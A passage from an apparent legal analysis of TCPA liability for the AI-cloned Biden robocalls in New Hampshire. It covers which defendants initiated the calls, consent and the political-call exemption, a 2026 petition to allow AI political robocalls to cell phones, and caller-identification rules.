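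The agency argument has a gap, though. Someone who hires an agent is liable for the agent's violations, so the argument requires that at least one agent violated the act. The magistrate judge did not say which agent initiated the calls, and in March 2025 the same court had assumed, for the sake of argument, that neither Voice Broadcasting nor Life did. The simplest answer is that Voice Broadcasting initiated them, since it placed the calls. A finding that Kramer himself was "so involved" as to have initiated them would have avoided the question.

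### Voice Broadcasting and Life

Voice Broadcasting and Life denied initiating the calls. They called themselves "middlemen" and insisted they had not known what the recording said, according to the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire's *Plaintiffs’ Consolidated Reply in Support of Their Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

The plaintiffs alleged that Voice Broadcasting leased equipment and software to clients who wanted to run calling campaigns, which makes it resemble TextMe. They also alleged that the company advertised that its staff would phone the people a client wanted to reach and play them the client's recording, which is close to a definition of placing calls. The second description fits Kramer's campaign better, because the company ran the calls for him.

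On 26 March 2025 Judge Steven McAuliffe refused to dismiss the claim against the two companies. He began with the FCC's 2013 definition, then quoted the agency's account of how the calls had passed from Kramer to Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo. That account never used the word "initiate" of any defendant, so he assumed "without deciding" that neither company had "actually" initiated the calls. The assumption was generous to them, because his own footnote quoted the FCC's notice proposing Kramer's fine, which said that Voice Broadcasting "had initiated 9,581 calls" using Life's services and equipment. He added that the plaintiffs might still prove this once the evidence was in.

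The claim survived the assumption. McAuliffe took the FCC's rulings to mean that the companies could still be liable, depending on "their knowledge of, and involvement in, the scheme". At this stage he had only to ask whether the complaint, taken as true, made that plausible, and he pointed to three allegations:

- Voice Broadcasting knew enough about the message and the false caller ID to suggest adding an opt-out sentence that used the same number.
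- It used spoofing technology to conceal who its clients were.
- Life provided the communications services that gave Voice Broadcasting's platform its ability to call.

The opt-out sentence was the most damaging of these. McAuliffe had relied on it earlier in the opinion in rejecting the companies' Voting Rights Act argument that Kramer alone was responsible for the content.

McAuliffe's reasoning is less clear than his result. He quoted the FCC's 2013 passage on vicarious liability at length, but that passage makes a company liable for the callers it hires. Here Kramer had hired Voice Broadcasting, so the passage supports the case against him more than the case against the companies. Under the 2015 ruling, being deeply involved in a call is one way of initiating it. It therefore makes little sense to assume that a company did not initiate a call and then ask how involved it was, unless the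 assumption is only that the company did not physically place the call, which is probably what McAuliffe meant.

Life had a stronger position than Voice Broadcasting because the allegation the judge cited about Life concerned the services it supplied, not its knowledge of the message. The plaintiffs tried to overcome this by calling Life an "alter ego" of Voice Broadcasting, since the same man controlled both, and by alleging that Life had falsely told Lingo it was entitled to use Sullivan's number. Both companies settled soon after the ruling, so no court tested the allegations against evidence.

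### Lingo and the conduit argument

Lingo was the furthest of the four defendants from the planning of the calls. In a June 2024 brief opposing an injunction, Lingo Telecom (2024) called itself "a neutral conduit". It argued that it had not controlled the recipients, timing or content of the calls, and that the law forbade it to listen in on them. The plaintiffs themselves had written that Voice Broadcasting initiated the calls. Lingo cited rulings about other intermediaries, including the calling platform CallFire, the prison phone company Securus and the dating app Grindr. It said that courts allowed TCPA claims against intermediaries only when they were "in on the misconduct".

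In August, in its last brief in support of dismissal, Lingo Telecom (2024) added that a Senate committee had reported in 1991 that the bill would apply to the people initiating a call and not "to the common carrier or other entity that transmits the call". Although the report is not part of the statute, it addresses this exact point and agrees with the ordinary meaning of "initiate".

The League of Women Voters of New Hampshire and its co-plaintiffs replied that Lingo had done more than carry the calls and had vouched for Sullivan's number at the highest level, relying on a form that Life had filled in in July 2021. They argued that this willfully enabled the spoofing and helped the calls get past other companies' blocking, that Lingo controlled whether the calls went through, and that it made money from robocalls. They produced letters from a state task force and the Federal Trade Commission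 complaining of unlawful traffic on Lingo's network, which the task force traced back to January 2020 or earlier.

Lingo answered that an inaccurate signature did not make it the caller. It argued that the signing system does not distinguish calls that comply with the TCPA from calls that don't, and that Congress gave private citizens no right to sue over violations of the signing rules. It also argued that willfully breaking those rules does not prove it knew the number was false. The FCC had charged it with breaking the signing rules, not the TCPA. These are good arguments, because the 2015 considerations about spoofing and unlawful use require willfulness or knowledge, and the signatures are better evidence that Lingo failed to check than that it knew.

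The decisions that went against phone companies involved stronger allegations that the companies knew about the illegal calls. In 2023 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the state attorney general's case against Smartbiz Telecom. Smartbiz had received about 250 notices of fraudulent calls on its network, and according to the ruling it kept connecting and profiting from them and refused to put checks in place. The calls could not have gone through without it. In *Hurley v. Messer* (2018), a West Virginia case, the internet phone companies Callcentric and RingCentral also said they were mere conduits. The court let the claim proceed because the plaintiff alleged that they knew about the illegal robocalls and had the right to stop them but did not. The plaintiffs had not yet proved their claims in either case.

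To put Lingo in the same position, the plaintiffs would have had to show that it received similar warnings before 21 January 2024 and ignored them. A history of bad traffic is some evidence of that, but weaker than 250 notices about particular calls. Lingo said it dropped Life as a customer as soon as it learned what had happened. No judge decided the point, because the plaintiffs and Lingo ended the claim by agreement on the day of McAuliffe's ruling.

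The law has since moved in Lingo's direction. Lingo had urged the court to ignore the FCC's totality test, citing an opinion in which Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a district court "is not bound by the FCC's interpretation". The plaintiffs responded that Lingo had cited no court that disregarded the agency's view. They pointed to *Spiegel v. EngageTel* (2019), in which an Illinois judge rejected the argument that the FCC's definition conflicts with the statute's plain language. In June 2025 the Supreme Court adopted Kavanaugh's position in *McLaughlin*. A carrier sued today can ask the judge to start from the ordinary meaning of "initiate", and few people would say that a phone company initiates its customers' calls.

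The change helps a company like Voice Broadcasting much less, because placing a call counts as initiating it on any reading. Someone like Kramer could now dispute that close involvement in a call is enough to initiate it, but he could still be liable under agency law, which does not depend on how the FCC defines "initiate."

### The people who made the voice

Carpenter and ElevenLabs played no part in placing the calls. Carpenter finished his work before Voice Broadcasting had a recording to play, and he did not choose the voters or the number. ElevenLabs' software is general-purpose and would have produced the same file for a podcast.

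In the TextMe ruling, the FCC held that the user initiated the invitation texts, even though TextMe wrote them and its own system sent them. Someone who supplies only the audio for a call has less of a role in placing it than TextMe had in sending those texts. The FCC's warning about knowingly allowing unlawful use does not cover that person, because it concerns people who offer a "calling platform". Agency law does not help a plaintiff here, since it makes the person who gives the orders liable for the acts of the person who carries them out. Kramer might be liable for something Carpenter did on his behalf, but Carpenter is not liable for what Kramer did.

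There are good reasons to leave the rule there. A call's legality depends mostly on facts the maker of the voice cannot see, such as whether the line is a home or cell phone and whether the person called has consented. Section 227(b) also treats recorded voices like artificial ones, so a rule that made Carpenter liable for supplying the audio could also apply to an actor or a recording studio. At $500 a call, a supplier paid $150 for the audio could owe several million dollars.

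Carpenter, however, was not in the same position as an ordinary studio. He had a script for a sitting president's voice that urged people not to vote on a particular Tuesday, so he could see the problem more easily than a phone company that never hears the calls it carries. A few software companies may also be easier to supervise than a great many callers. Kramer boasted that anyone could repeat what he had done for $500. The League's lawyers answered that doing so also "requires participation by these companies", meaning those that handled the calls, which suggests that calling companies can stop such a scheme too.

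A court willing to use the FCC's 2015 test could stretch it to cover the maker of a cloned voice, because its list of considerations is open-ended. But the FCC told decision-makers to consider the purposes of the act, and Congress was concerned with the nuisance of automated calls. The case against Carpenter is about impersonation and discouraging people from voting. Those concerns support passing a law on voice cloning, but they give little reason to conclude that Carpenter made 9,581 phone calls by sending an email.

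His position would be different if he had helped run the campaign, for instance by choosing whom to call or loading the file into the dialing system, because he would then have taken part in placing the calls.

### Companies that supply both the voice and the calls

Supplying the voice is harder to separate from making the call when one company does both. Some AI calling services generate the speech, hold the conversation and dial the numbers for a business customer. The FCC's rulings on apps and dialing companies are a reasonable guide to how the TCPA applies to these services, though it wrote them with simpler software in mind.

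A customer who uploads a list, sets the hours and tells the software what to say does roughly what Kramer did, and more than a TextMe user does. That customer is more likely than the service to be the initiator, even though the service's computers place the call, because TextMe's system also sent its users' messages. If the software decides whom to call and when, the company operating it looks more like Glide. The operator is also more likely to count as the initiator if its model composes the replies during the call, because the customer then has less control over the content. Under the TextMe ruling, that would be a concern but probably not decisive while the customer still decides whom to call and when.

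The amount of work the operator's own staff do may matter just as much. In *Cunningham v. Montes* (2019), a federal court in Wisconsin wrote that a provider of dialing services "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers". By Lingo's account, the company in that case had set up and run some clients' campaigns from start to finish. When the FCC proposed a fine against another robocall platform, Dialing Services, it treated the company as having made or initiated its clients' calls because of its involvement in the process, according to *FCC Reaffirms Potential TCPA Liability for Text Message Platforms*, which argued that the FCC should apply the 2015 test instead. An AI service whose employees build the script, load the list and start the calls would be in a weak position under either approach.

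A service that lets customers display any number they choose risks being accused of willfully enabling spoofing. Offering voice clones of real people is a less certain ground for liability. In 2015 the FCC was concerned with operators that know their clients are using the platform unlawfully, which under § 227(b) means calling without the necessary consent. An operator might know that a customer is imitating a senator but not know whether the people on the customer's list agreed to be called.

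## When consent is needed, and the exception for political calls

A caller may use an artificial or prerecorded voice on any line that § 227(b) protects if the person called has consented beforehand. Without consent, the call's legality depends on the type of line and the purpose of the call. The FCC allows recorded political calls to home landlines without consent, and the three voters who sued over the New Hampshire calls all answered on landlines.

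### Working out whether a call needs consent

Congress wrote the bans in § 227(b)(1) and allowed the FCC to make exceptions to them. The agency's version, with the exceptions, is in its rules at 47 CFR § 64.1200(a). For a call that opens with an artificial or recorded voice, the main rules work like this:

1. In an emergency that affects people's health or safety, the caller needs no consent on any line.
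2. If the call advertises or sells something, the FCC requires signed, written consent for both cell phones and home landlines.
3. If the call goes to a cell phone and sells nothing, the caller still needs prior express consent, though not in writing. The FCC has exempted a few kinds of call, such as notices about package deliveries, but not political calls.
4. If the call goes to a home landline and sells nothing, the caller needs no consent for up to three calls in any 30 days, but must honor requests to stop.

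Tax-exempt nonprofits and health care providers face somewhat looser consent rules. A charity, for example, doesn't need signed consent to robocall a cell phone, even when it is selling something.

The landline exemption for noncommercial calls dates from 1992, the year after Congress passed the TCPA. Section 227(b)(2)(B) lets the FCC exempt residential calls that are "not made for a commercial purpose", and the agency exempted the whole category. The exemption doesn't mention politics, but it covers a candidate's recording, a pollster's questionnaire and a school's snow-day notice because these calls aren't meant to sell anything.

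For three decades callers could send as many of these recordings as they liked. In 2019 Congress told the FCC to limit the number of calls under its exemptions, and since July 2023 each caller has been limited to three a month to the same house. Six campaigns can therefore send a house 18 recordings in a month. Joining the National Do Not Call Registry does not stop these calls, because campaign calls are exempt from it, as the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules* explains.

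Cell phones get more protection largely because in 1991 their owners commonly paid by the minute to receive calls. Congress put them in the same clause as any service "for which the called party is charged". Few Americans pay by the minute now, but the same recorded call can still be lawful to a person's landline and unlawful to their cell phone. Because people can move a landline number to a cell phone, the FCC gives callers a 15-day grace period after a transfer.

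### Whose consent counts

Prior express consent needs no special wording. Since 1992 the FCC has treated people who knowingly give out a phone number as agreeing to calls at that number, unless they say otherwise. Courts generally limit this to calls connected with the reason for giving it. Bradley Van Patten gave a gym his cell number when he applied for membership, canceled within days, and three years later received texts inviting him to come back. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2017 that he had consented to such messages and never withdrawn his consent.

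On that approach, a supporter who writes her cell number on a campaign's sign-up sheet has probably agreed to hear from the campaign, but a voter whose number a consultant finds in a purchased file has not. Kramer's file identified people by the primary they had voted in, which suggests that whoever compiled it used voter records. The three plaintiffs alleged that they had never agreed to the call.

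Consent also has to come from the person the call actually reaches. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a customer's consent did not protect Credit One Bank when it repeatedly called a child's phone that now had the customer's old number.

Section 227(b) doesn't require callers to get consent from the person whose voice they imitate, and someone whose voice is cloned without permission can't sue under it unless he gets one of the calls himself. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025), the plaintiffs wanted a nationwide injunction that would have required this consent by barring AI robocalls impersonating anyone "without that person's express, prior written consent".

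The harm that Congress had in mind does not depend on whether the recipient believes the call. Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that the three voters had suffered no injury, since they had realized the message was fake and had voted anyway. Judge McAuliffe rejected the argument. On the TCPA claim, he cited a Massachusetts federal court's conclusion that even a technical violation of the act is an injury in itself. On the claims under New Hampshire's election laws, he quoted the Ninth Circuit's statement in Van Patten's case that unsolicited telemarketing calls and texts "invade the privacy and disturb the solitude of their recipients". The voters had alleged that the call came around dinner time and intruded on their private time.

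Someone who believed a fake message may have no claim under the Act if she had consented to the call. For example, if a voter gave a campaign her cell number and agreed to recorded calls, and the campaign then sent her a false message in a rival's voice, she would need to sue under another law.

### Written and spoken consent

Congress required only "prior express consent", and the FCC added that consent to sales calls must be written. Since October 2013, the agency has required a signed agreement, which can be electronic, that clearly authorizes sales calls using an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. The seller can't make signing a condition of a purchase. Two federal appeals courts have recently ruled that the FCC required more than the statute allows.

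One of the cases concerned comparison-shopping websites, where a visitor who asks for an insurance quote may also agree, with one click, to calls from a long list of "marketing partners". In December 2023 the FCC adopted a rule that limited each consent to one seller and required the calls to relate to the website where the person gave consent. An insurance marketing group challenged the rule, and in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC* (2025) the Eleventh Circuit struck it down three days before it was due to take effect. The judges reasoned that, under the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent", a person can clearly agree to hear from several companies at once.

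In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* (2026), the Fifth Circuit went further. The plaintiff had given a pest control company his cell number when he signed up for its service, and he sued over recorded calls asking him to schedule a renewal inspection. The court, which did not have to follow the FCC's rule after *McLaughlin*, held that the statute allows either oral or written consent, even for a sales call. The decision binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Elsewhere, a seller who relies on spoken consent risks liability, because the FCC's rule still requires a signature and another court may enforce it.

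Political callers gain little from either ruling, since the FCC never required written consent for calls that sell nothing. The rulings could matter more for AI. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to obtain an additional, explicit consent to calls that use AI. EPIC and other consumer groups told the agency that the extra consent was unnecessary for many of these calls. A company that challenged such a rule could now cite *Insurance Marketing Coalition*, because the FCC would again be adding a condition to the statute's plain words.

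### One cloned voice, four calls

Suppose someone clones a governor's voice and uses it in a recorded call asking people to vote for a candidate. If the call goes to home landlines, the caller doesn't need consent. The caller must still call each line no more than three times in 30 days, identify himself and offer a working way to refuse more calls. The FCC's 2024 ruling that AI voices are artificial does not change this, because the exemption covers artificial voices as well as recorded ones. Other laws may still forbid the imitation.

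Sending the same recording to cell phones is unlawful unless each person called has consented. This is so even if the governor approved the recording, what he appears to say is true, and the caller rings only once. Under § 227(b), each person who received it without consenting could claim $500.

If the governor's voice recommends a brand of solar panel, the call is telemarketing. The landline exemption for noncommercial calls then doesn't apply, and the FCC's rule requires written consent for calls to both landlines and cell phones. In the three Fifth Circuit states, spoken consent would be enough to defeat a private suit. People on the Do Not Call Registry may have a separate complaint.

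A scam call might use a cloned voice to tell people that they owe the state money and must pay today. Without consent, such a call to a cell phone is plainly unlawful, for the same reason as the political call. A call to a landline is harder to classify because it depends on what counts as a commercial purpose. The caller is not selling anything, so the call is probably not telemarketing in the FCC's sense. But he wants money, and a court would be unlikely to describe fraud as noncommercial speech. Even if it did, he would not meet the exemption's conditions, because a swindler would not identify himself or offer a genuine way to opt out. The TCPA is of limited use against someone already prepared to commit fraud, though it may help with the companies that carry his calls.

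### The voters' claim and the exemption

The people who sued over the New Hampshire recording, a political message, had received it on landlines. Voice Broadcasting and Life therefore argued that their calls needed no consent. They relied on an October 2024 consumer guide in which the FCC wrote that political campaign robocalls are "permitted when made to landline telephones, even without prior express consent".

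The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire pointed out in a footnote that the companies had stopped quoting the guide one sentence too soon. The guide goes on to describe the New Hampshire calls and to say that cloned voices in common scam robocalls are "illegal in many cases". That was awkward for the companies, but it doesn't answer their argument, because the exemption matters only for calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice.

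McAuliffe did not decide whether the calls were exempt "political calls". He wrote that he didn't need to, because even exempt calls must have a working way to opt out, and these offered only Sullivan's private number. He concluded that the complaint stated a plausible claim and let it go forward.

If he had decided the point, the companies would have had a reasonable case that the calls were noncommercial. The recording sold nothing, and nobody has suggested that Kramer expected to make money from the people who heard it. Kramer paid Voice Broadcasting for its work, but campaigns usually pay someone to place their calls, and the exemption would rarely protect them if that payment made a call commercial. The plaintiffs could answer that trying to keep people from voting is not campaigning in any normal sense. That is a fair description of the calls, but the rule depends on whether their purpose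 was commercial.

The plaintiffs' better argument is that the companies did not meet the exemption's conditions. A noncommercial call to a home is exempt only if the caller keeps to the three-call limit and honors opt-out requests as the FCC's other rules require. On the natural reading, a caller who offers no working way to opt out is outside the exemption, so the call needed consent and the person called can sue under § 227(b). The companies could reply that none of the three plaintiffs had asked them to stop, so there was no request to honor. The missing opt-out would then break a separate rule that private citizens may not be able to enforce. McAuliffe's opinion does not address this reply. His result makes sense only if the missing opt-out is enough to support a claim under § 227(b), but he doesn't explain why it would be.

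The number of calls may also matter. Kramer's list of 5,000 people and Lingo's revised count of 13,235 calls average out to more than two and a half calls per person. If both figures are right and the company kept redialing unanswered numbers, some lines may have received more than three attempts. A court would have to decide whether an unanswered attempt counts toward the limit.

The claim that the calls broke the consent rule is plausible for landlines, but no judge has upheld it against a defendant who contested it. The magistrate judge's 2025 finding against Kramer came by default, so nobody argued on his behalf that the calls were exempt as political calls. Someone who received the call on a cell phone would have had a simpler case, because that exemption would not have applied.

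### The fine on Wohl and Burkman

The FCC has used the consent rule against voter suppression in a case that did not involve AI. In 2020, tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas received robocalls falsely warning that voting by mail could expose them to arrest and debt collection (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, Associated Press). Jacob Wohl and John Burkman, two conservative activists known for political hoaxes, were behind the calls.

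In June 2023 the FCC fined Jacob Wohl, Jack Burkman and Burkman's firm $5,134,500. The fine covered 1,141 recorded calls to cell phones, at $4,500 each, which violated the TCPA because the people called had not consented. The recording named both men, and the caller ID showed Burkman's own number, so the agency could not have charged them with spoofing as it later charged Kramer.

Wohl and Burkman would have broken the same rule by sending the same cell phones an accurate reminder of when the polls opened, because the violation did not depend on the lie about voting by mail. Voters who objected to the content had to use other laws. A federal court in New York found that the message could amount to intimidation under the Voting Rights Act, and McAuliffe relied heavily on that court's decisions when he let the Voting Rights Act claim over the New Hampshire calls go ahead.

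The FCC could also have pursued Kramer for calling cell phones without consent, since his list of several thousand voters almost certainly included some. It would have had to separate those calls from the ones to landlines, where the exemption for political calls might apply. The false caller ID was a violation regardless of the type of line.

### Political calls and the First Amendment

In 2015 Congress amended § 227(b) to allow robocalls made solely to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. The American Association of Political Consultants and three other organizations, which wanted to make political robocalls to cell phones, asked the courts to strike down the entire cell phone ban. They argued that the government could not allow calls about debts while forbidding calls about elections.

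In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants challenged the robocall ban before the Supreme Court. Six justices concluded that the ban's exception for government debts violated the First Amendment because it favored speech on one subject over speech on others. Seven agreed that the remedy was to remove the exception and leave the rest of the ban standing, so the ban still applied to political consultants and now also applied to collectors of government debts. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the main opinion, observed that Americans are "largely united in their disdain for robocalls", and he did not accept that one exception proved the government had stopped caring about privacy.

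Justice Neil Gorsuch objected to this outcome. He argued that the plaintiffs had sued for the right to speak, and the Court had responded by restricting someone else's speech. He would have barred the government from enforcing the ban against them. Kavanaugh responded that when a law treats people unequally, a court can fix the problem by either withdrawing the benefit or extending it, and that Congress would have preferred to keep the ban.

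*Barr* is the main obstacle for anyone who claims a constitutional right to send political recordings to cell phones without consent. The Court left in place a general consent requirement that covers political calls, even though political speech gets the strongest First Amendment protection. The Court did not say that the FCC must keep requiring consent for political calls. Under § 227(b)(2)(C), the agency may exempt calls to cell phones that are not charged to the person called, subject to conditions that protect privacy.

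### Club for Growth's petition

On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, asked the FCC to use that power. The group wanted political callers to be allowed to make noncommercial calls to cell phones with an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one, without consent. The petition covers all such callers, not just Club for Growth, according to The Dispute Index's summary, *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). The group planned to spend $175 million on the midterm elections in November.

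The FCC can waive its own rules but not an act of Congress, so the group would need both a waiver of the rules and an exemption from the statute. It called its filing a request for a waiver, but the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the notice that opened the petition to public comment on 4 September, notes that it also seeks an exemption.

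The group proposed the conditions that already apply to landlines: no more than three calls from one caller in 30 days, an automated opt-out and a do-not-call list kept by each caller. It also accepted that the people called must not be charged for the calls. It argued that the present rules "chill important political speech", and that AI would let campaigns reach more voters, including in more languages, and make polls more accurate. It also argued that a waiver would make the law more uniform, since callers can already send unsolicited political recordings to landlines.

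The old difference in cost between calls to cell phones and landlines has mostly gone, so the argument for treating them the same is fair. The FCC could do that just as easily by requiring consent on landlines as by dropping it for cell phones, and the limit of three calls to landlines was a step toward requiring it. Dropping consent for cell phones would also be a much larger change, because nearly everyone carries one.

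David McIntosh, the group's president, made the narrower argument that political speech should get the treatment the FCC already gives calls about deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments, according to Reuters. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), another version of the Associated Press story, reports that he also said a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as news of a delivery.

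Delivery notices and bank alerts, which the FCC has exempted from the consent requirement, are a weaker comparison for political calls than they seem. The 2014 exemption for delivery notices covered only calls to the person expecting the package, and the 2015 exemption for bank alerts covered only numbers that customers had given their banks. Each call went to someone who already had dealings with the caller and had a reason to want the information. A political campaign that calls a purchased list has no such connection with the people on it.

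The constitutional version of the argument also faces a difficulty after *Barr*. If the exemptions for deliveries and bank alerts unlawfully favor some subjects over politics, a court might strike them down, as the Supreme Court did with the exemption for government debts, instead of exempting political calls. An exemption for political calls alone could face the same objection from a charity that wanted to call cell phones about a blood drive.

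The group also denied that these were robocalls, saying that a person starts each call and an AI agent then conducts an interview, according to Shepardson (2026) in *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*. That might take the calls outside some definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes robocalls as calls that an autodialer makes and that carry an artificial or prerecorded voice. But § 227(b) covers calls that use either an autodialer or such a voice. Having a person start each call avoids only the autodialer, and the group would not have needed to ask for FCC approval if its calls were already lawful.

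Shepardson's report also mistakenly links the group to a system in which a "perfunctory human being" clicks a button to send thousands of texts an hour. The FCC's notice asked for comments on two petitions, and the phrase comes from the other one, in which Joe Shields asked the agency to rule that such systems are autodialers.

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, told the Associated Press that granting the petition would bring "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". In a joint comment, groups including Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America predicted that political robocalls would enrage much of the public. That objection and Gomez's concern about unwanted calls fit the purpose of the consent rule. EPIC argued in separate comments that an interruption is at least as harmful when the call is political.

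Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) explained in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* why the proposed limits would do little. A limit of three calls a month from each caller means little when many committees, campaigns and nonprofits could all be calling. The petition would also give callers ten days to act on a request to stop, so a request made in the last week before an election might have no effect until voting was over. This is probably the strongest practical objection, and it applies to the landline exemption as well.

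Other critics were more worried about what the calls would say. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) and Common Dreams' *'The Risk Here Is Severe'* (2026) report that Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, warned that campaigns could imitate an opponent's voice. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that an AI agent might make false promises on a candidate's behalf or give voters incomplete information. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology added that voters might not know what the agent was doing with the information they gave it.

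These dangers are serious, but the consent rule protects against them only indirectly. A campaign can already send calls in a rival's cloned voice to landlines without breaking the rule, and to the cell phones of supporters who have consented. Swenson notes that state and federal laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply if the FCC granted the petition. Harper replied that the waiver would weaken a major deterrent.

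The fine on Wohl and Burkman supports him. The FCC could punish the calls under the TCPA because they went to cell phones without consent. If the petition had been granted by then, callers who stayed within three calls and included a proper opt-out could have sent the same false message to the same phones without breaking the consent rule. Someone would have had to prove intimidation or deception instead, which is harder than showing that nobody on a list had agreed to a call.

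The Associated Press reported that the agency could rule as soon as late October, after the comment period closed on the 19th. But according to EconoTimes, an FCC spokesperson told Al Jazeera that no order on the petition was planned and that asking for public comment was routine. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), published on 28 October, reports that a spokesperson told Reuters there were "zero plans" to act. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree. The FCC could still take up the petition after the election on 3 November, since having no plans to act is not a refusal. Unless it grants the petition, a political caller needs the phone owner's consent to use an AI voice in a call to a cell phone.

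## What a recorded message must say about who is calling

A caller who has consent, or who doesn't need it, still has to say who is calling. Congress told the FCC in § 227(d)(3) to set standards for systems that send artificial or recorded voice messages by phone. The standards must require each message to begin by clearly stating the identity of the business, person or other entity initiating the call, and to give that party's telephone number or address during or after the message. They must also require the system to free the line within five seconds of a signal that the person called has hung up.

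### Name, number and opt-out

The FCC put the duties about the message into 47 CFR § 64.1200(b) and made them stricter. eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, the government's online copy of the rule as it stood on 20 July 2026, contains three requirements:

1. Name: the message must begin with the identity of whoever is "responsible for initiating the call". A business has to use the name it registered with its state's corporation authority.
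2. Number: during or after the message, the caller must give a telephone number for the responsible party, other than the number of the machine that placed the call. It can't be one that costs more than an ordinary call. For sales calls, and for calls to landlines under one of the FCC's exemptions, people must be able to use it during business hours to ask for no more calls.
3. Opt-out: within two seconds of giving the name, the message must offer an automated way to refuse further calls by speaking or pressing a key, with brief instructions. Using it must put the person's number on the caller's do-not-call list and end the call immediately. A message left on an answering machine must also give a toll-free number that leads straight to the automated system.

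The name and number are necessary in every artificial or recorded message. The opt-out applies to fewer calls:

| Call with an artificial or recorded voice | Name and number | Automated opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Sales call to a cell phone or landline | Yes | Yes |
| Political call to a landline without consent | Yes | Yes |
| Political call to a cell phone with consent | Yes | No |
| Emergency call | Yes | No |

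Someone who agreed to recorded campaign calls on her cell phone may withdraw her consent by any reasonable method, and the caller has at most ten business days to act on her request. But the recording doesn't have to offer her a key to press to opt out, so she may have to write down the number and call it.

Under § 64.1200(d), callers who use the landline exemption must also have a written do-not-call policy, train their staff, and honor each do-not-call request for five years. These duties suit a permanent campaign organization better than a consultant who spends a weekend arranging one evening's calls.

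Congress required recorded messages to name the entity "initiating" the call, while the FCC requires them to name the one "responsible for initiating" it. The FCC's wording is more useful against someone like Kramer, who dialed nothing and could have argued that Voice Broadcasting initiated the calls. He would have found it much harder to deny that he was responsible for them.

### How the New Hampshire message measured up

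The cloned voice began with the date of the primary and never gave a name, not even Biden's. Listeners had only the sound of the voice and the word "malarkey" to suggest who was speaking. The message therefore broke the first requirement, and a genuine recording by Biden that opened the same way would have broken it too. The violation is easy to prove because the transcript contains no name, and nobody has to show what listeners believed.

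The recording ended with Sullivan's cell phone number, which did not meet the second requirement because she had no connection with the calls and could not stop them.

Voice Broadcasting's added passage offered two ways to opt out, pressing two or calling Sullivan's number. Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that the transcript in the plaintiffs' complaint showed an adequate opt-out.

In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), Judge McAuliffe of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire quoted the opt-out rule in full and noted that the recording sent people to a private number associated with Sullivan. He wrote that such a mechanism "plainly fails to comply" with the regulations. He was deciding only whether the case could go forward, but evidence at a trial would probably not have changed this conclusion, since it depended on the wording of the message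 and the rule.

McAuliffe quoted the instruction to press two but did not discuss it. The FCC accepts a key press as an opt-out method, so if pressing two added people to a do-not-call list for Kramer's calls, the companies could have argued that the message offered a valid opt-out. They would still have lost, for two reasons. The opt-out must come within two seconds of the caller's name, and this message gave no name and put the opt-out last. Kramer had also asked the company to leave the message on answering machines, and those copies needed a toll-free number connected to an automated system. The message gave Sullivan's number, which was for an ordinary New Hampshire cell phone.

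If Kramer had obeyed the identification rule, his recording would have begun by announcing a message from Steve Kramer, and it would have fooled far fewer people, however good the imitation. The rule is therefore more useful against an impersonator than the consent rule, because a caller can satisfy the consent rule, or fall within the landline exemption, and still deceive the people who answer.

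### Whether the person called can sue over a missing name

Sections 227(b) and 227(c) both give people a right to sue. Section 227(c) protects residential customers from sales calls they object to, and lets them sue over violations of the FCC's rules under that subsection if the same entity has called them more than once in 12 months. Section 227(d), which covers identification, contains no right to sue.

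The FCC gathered its rules into § 64.1200 without saying which subsection of the TCPA each one rests on. As a result, courts and lawyers have had to argue over what the agency intended, according to the National Law Review's *Thrown Out* (2022).

Most courts have concluded that the FCC was carrying out § 227(d) when it issued § 64.1200(b), which contains the three requirements, so the person called cannot sue over violations. A federal court in New Mexico held this in *Escano v. RCI* (November 2022), following the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Charvat v. NMP* (2011). These courts are probably right, because the first two requirements repeat § 227(d)(3) almost word for word.

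Charvat had sought damages more than once for the same calls. According to the law firm Severson, he complained of 33 calls, alleging that 31 used a recorded voice without his consent and 31 left out the name of the entity behind them. The Sixth Circuit ruled that a plaintiff can collect separate damages for one call only if the provisions he sues under address different harms.

Courts disagree more about a second identification rule, § 64.1200(d)(4), which covers sales calls and calls to landlines under the FCC's exemptions. It requires the name of the individual caller, the name of the person or entity behind the call, and a telephone number or address. In *Burdge v. Ass'n Health Care Mgmt. Inc* (vLex), the court treated a failure to give this information as a "technical and procedural" violation, which puts it under § 227(d) and rules out a private suit.

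Texas judge Brantley Starr allowed a claim under another part of § 64.1200(d). Manatt's *Texas Court Finds Private Right of Action for Do Not Call Violation* reports that Shannon Powers and two others sued One Technologies, which sells credit scores, for having no procedure for keeping a do-not-call list. The company argued that the rule came from § 227(d), but Starr refused to dismiss the claim. Manatt counted his court among a growing number that allow such suits. Powers's claim concerned the list rather than a missing name, so a later judge could follow both Starr and the court in *Burdge*.

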